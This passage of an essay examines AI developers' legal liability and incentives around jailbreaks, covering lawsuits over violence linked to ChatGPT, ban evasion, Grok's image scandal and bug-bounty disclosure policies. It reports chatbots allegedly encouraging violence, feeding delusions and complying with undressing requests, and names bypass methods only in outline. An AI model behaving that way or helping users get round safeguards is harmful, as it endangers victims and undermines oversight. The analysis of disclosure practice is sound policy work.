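When a user attacks other people, the plaintiffs usually have no relationship with the developer, and the case depends on what the developer knew. Survivors and victims' families have sued OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. One plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. OpenAI responded that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and on 25 November 2026 OpenAI was still asking a federal court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

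American law doesn't generally require people to protect strangers from somebody else's crime, but it makes exceptions for special relationships. In 1976, for example, California's supreme court held that a psychotherapist may have to protect a person whom a patient threatens. It is an open question whether a chatbot company's relationship with its users is anything like a therapist's with patients, and extending the duty to hundreds of millions of conversations would be a large step. But each time a company's own monitoring flags a conversation, it becomes harder for the company to argue that it couldn't have known.

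OpenAI has that difficulty in the litigation over Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had closed her account in June 2025 for breaking its rules on violent content. It didn't tell the police because it judged that the material fell short of an imminent and credible risk. She later used a second account. The province, a school district and private plaintiffs are suing OpenAI and Altman, and the province claims that failing to alert the police was negligent, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

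Opening a second account after a ban bypasses a safeguard, but it isn't a jailbreak because it requires no special prompt. It is probably worse for OpenAI than a jailbreak. A clever jailbreak can show how hard the user worked to deceive the company. The ban shows that the company had already identified this user as a problem, and her return suggests that the ban achieved little. But a developer that did no monitoring would have had no ban to explain. If courts punish companies for what they notice, they could discourage monitoring, one of the few safeguards that still work after a jailbreak. Courts would avoid rewarding ignorance if they asked whether a company acted reasonably on what it knew and whether it should have looked harder.

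On 3 December the judge refused OpenAI's request to keep the conversations sealed and ordered most of them made public. She let the company redact instructions for making explosives or other weapons. The chats may show whether ChatGPT helped, refused or did something in between, which matters for causation.

A third case involves a direct warning to the company. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him plan violence while he stalked her, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. The complaint in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) includes a claim of negligent entrustment, the rule that makes people liable for lending a car to a driver they know is drunk. Under that theory, a developer that keeps serving a user it knows to be dangerous can't defend itself by pointing to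 his misuse of the product, because the expected misuse is the reason it should have refused him.

OpenAI said it suspended the man's account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. The woman sued the next day, and her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. Within about a week, the judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and hand over the chat logs (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). The emergency order was meant to protect her and did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

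### Suits that don't need a victim

State governments can sue over what a company said about its product. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. Florida had brought a similar case in June. The complaints note that some of the guardrails are easy to bypass.

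In a suit of this kind, a bypass hurts the developer because it is evidence that a statement about safety was wrong. It doesn't matter much whether the user broke the terms of use or could have found the answer in a book. The wording of the statement matters more, since one successful jailbreak disproves "our model can't be used to plan violence," but hundreds might not disprove "our safeguards reduce misuse." The states have yet to prove their allegations, and most of what they describe, such as bad medical advice and the encouragement of delusions, involves no bypass.

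Developers can also sue the people who bypass their safeguards. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that it accused of stealing customers' keys to its hosted OpenAI models, building software to get around the filters, and selling access to others, who used it to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things. The bypass helps the developer's case because it shows that the defendants knew they lacked permission. Such a suit can shut down a website and expose the people behind it, though it does little against sellers in countries that ignore American courts. It also requires the company to state publicly that outsiders defeated its safeguards.

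#### The fight over SB 3444

Some developers have asked legislators to limit what they could owe. Illinois' SB 3444 would restrict liability for mass harm that can be traced to frontier AI. OpenAI testified for the bill in April 2026 but withdrew its support after a public backlash, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Anthropic lobbied against it from the start, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

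There is a reasonable case for limiting developers' liability, because a single catastrophe could bankrupt a company that had taken every sensible precaution, and insurers struggle to price an event that has never happened. But a limit on liability for mass harm removes the financial incentive to prevent the harms where jailbreaks add the most expected damage. That incentive is already too weak, because a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so it has the same financial reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster as a $10 trillion one. Lawsuits are better at deterring frequent, moderate harms, and regulators probably have to act before the largest ones happen.

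### Embarrassment and harm

A jailbreak can also damage a developer's reputation, and the damage depends on how the output looks. In January 2024, a customer of the delivery company DPD got its chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how useless DPD was. The exchange endangered nobody, but it spread worldwide and the company switched the feature off. By contrast, an accurate, well-organised answer about how to grow a pathogen would look dull in a screenshot, and few readers could tell whether it was correct.

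Bad publicity is a poor measure of risk because it tends to follow outputs that are short, rude, sexual or about a famous person, and that anyone can understand at a glance. Most of these, such as a chatbot's insult about a classmate, add almost no danger. Jailbreaks are also easier to report on than ordinary failures because somebody has usually posted the proof.

The scandal over Grok in January 2026 doesn't fit this division. Users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot of the company now called SpaceXAI, to alter photographs of real people to make them appear undressed or nearly undressed, and it complied on an enormous scale. Some of the pictures showed children. Governments opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. The scandal humiliated the company, but it also involved serious harm to the people in the pictures. The uplift was real,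 because anyone with an account could get such an image by typing one sentence and had a public place to post it.

The incident also involved little jailbreaking, since most users could simply ask Grok without having to trick it. A test of how well Grok resists jailbreaks could have missed the problem entirely because there was so little to bypass. A company that refuses nothing has no bypasses to report, so people who judge a developer by its jailbreak record should first check what it tries to block.

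Reputational damage from a jailbreak can cost a developer business customers, who don't want their own chatbots in the news and might also fear that a regulator will switch off a model they depend on. Fable 5's customers lost access to the model for more than two weeks because of a bypass that Anthropic considers minor. But safeguards also cost sales, through refused requests and rules on keeping data. The effect of a jailbreak report on revenue would be difficult to isolate, because such reports tend to come out within days of a launch, when sales are changing for other reasons.

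### Do developers care more about image than harm?

People who report jailbreaks often suspect so. Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the AI safety programme MATS, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, make the case in the most detail. Both want developers to change their policies, and both write partly from personal experience.

Researchers found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had a concrete way to report jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Both companies run bug bounties, but a researcher has to be accepted into the program, sign a non-disclosure agreement, and submit findings that the company grades against criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from revealing jailbreaks without permission, even after the company has fixed them. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. If a jailbreak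 also works on a competitor's model, the researcher may not be free to tell the competitor.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability-reporting programmes they have. Google argues that such problems take "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" to fix and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but not describe a jailbreak method. SpaceXAI provides an email address for reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

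#### The fear of a written record

A company may leave an email unanswered because it has too few staff, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a legal motive as well. Scholars warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could "later help plaintiffs establish negligence". This fear has some basis, since the plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge suits rely on what OpenAI had noticed.

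Ignoring reports is a poor legal strategy, though. A plaintiff's lawyer can find the researcher who sent the report and kept a copy of the email. A jury may well award punitive damages if it learns that a company never replied to a warning about chemical weapons. Fixing the problem carries less legal risk than people tend to assume, because American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair as proof of earlier negligence. So a developer with good lawyers should want to receive reports and act on them. The incentive to stay ignorant is stronger before anyone has sent a report, when a company is deciding whether to invite them at all.

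#### Reasons for secrecy

Non-disclosure agreements serve a legitimate purpose when a working jailbreak for biological weapons would be dangerous in the hands of anyone who read about it and the developer needs time to fix it. Those reasons justify silence for weeks or months, and perhaps permanent silence about the exact prompts and answers. But they don't justify a permanent ban on saying that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was, or how long the repair took, because such a ban mostly protects the company.

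Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks differently. After the government's intervention over Fable 5, it opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where anyone can submit a jailbreak. Participants aren't paid, but they sign no non-disclosure agreement, can publish once they have agreed on the timing, and can inform other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure explains the difference between the two programmes better than the severity of the risk. They are probably right about the timing, but there is also a safety reason for the difference, because developers can patch a software flaw once they know about it but can't withdraw a method for making a pathogen after it has spread.

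A company's interests and the public's also diverge over grading. Developers like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, and a confirmed universal jailbreak undermines that claim. In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment, which indicates little outside input. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-.

#### What the spending suggests

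Some of the leading developers act as though they care about more than their image. OpenAI's huge automated search for universal jailbreaks and Anthropic's extra staff for Fable 5 both targeted cyberattacks, and Anthropic accepts that its classifiers will annoy paying customers. A developer that cared only about its image would concentrate on outputs that embarrass it and neglect those that only an expert would recognise as dangerous.

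Anthropic's choices about what not to block are more revealing than its spending, which can also be a form of advertising. It doesn't try to keep Claude's system prompt secret, although hackers like to publish such prompts as trophies. Its cyber classifiers aren't meant to stop people from taking malware apart to see how it works or asking about famous old vulnerabilities, though both could look alarming in a screenshot. The classifiers also don't cover cheating in video games, solving CAPTCHAs, or fraud and scams, even though fraud and scams hurt far more people than game cheats do. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of the excluded topics.

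This is good evidence that Anthropic chooses what to block based on its view of the harm. It isn't evidence about SpaceXAI or Meta, and it doesn't excuse Anthropic's restrictions on what researchers may say. A company can care about preventing a catastrophe and also prefer that nobody hear how close its safeguards came to failing. Motives are hard to establish from outside, and for most purposes it matters more whether concern for its reputation leads the company to fix dangerous jailbreaks or to hide them.

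Conventional software companies faced this problem decades ago. Since 1988 a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute has taken reports of security flaws, passed them to every affected company, and published them after allowing a limited time for repairs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar body for jailbreaks that would also grade severity by a common standard, pay researchers, and publish how long each developer takes to fix a problem. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the existing centre, though developers don't have to take part.

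An independent body would also change developers' incentives. A developer couldn't avoid a record by leaving an email unanswered, because the body would keep its own dated record. After an attack, a company that had fixed a reported jailbreak in two days could also use that record to prove its diligence, and a jury might believe it more readily than the company's own account.
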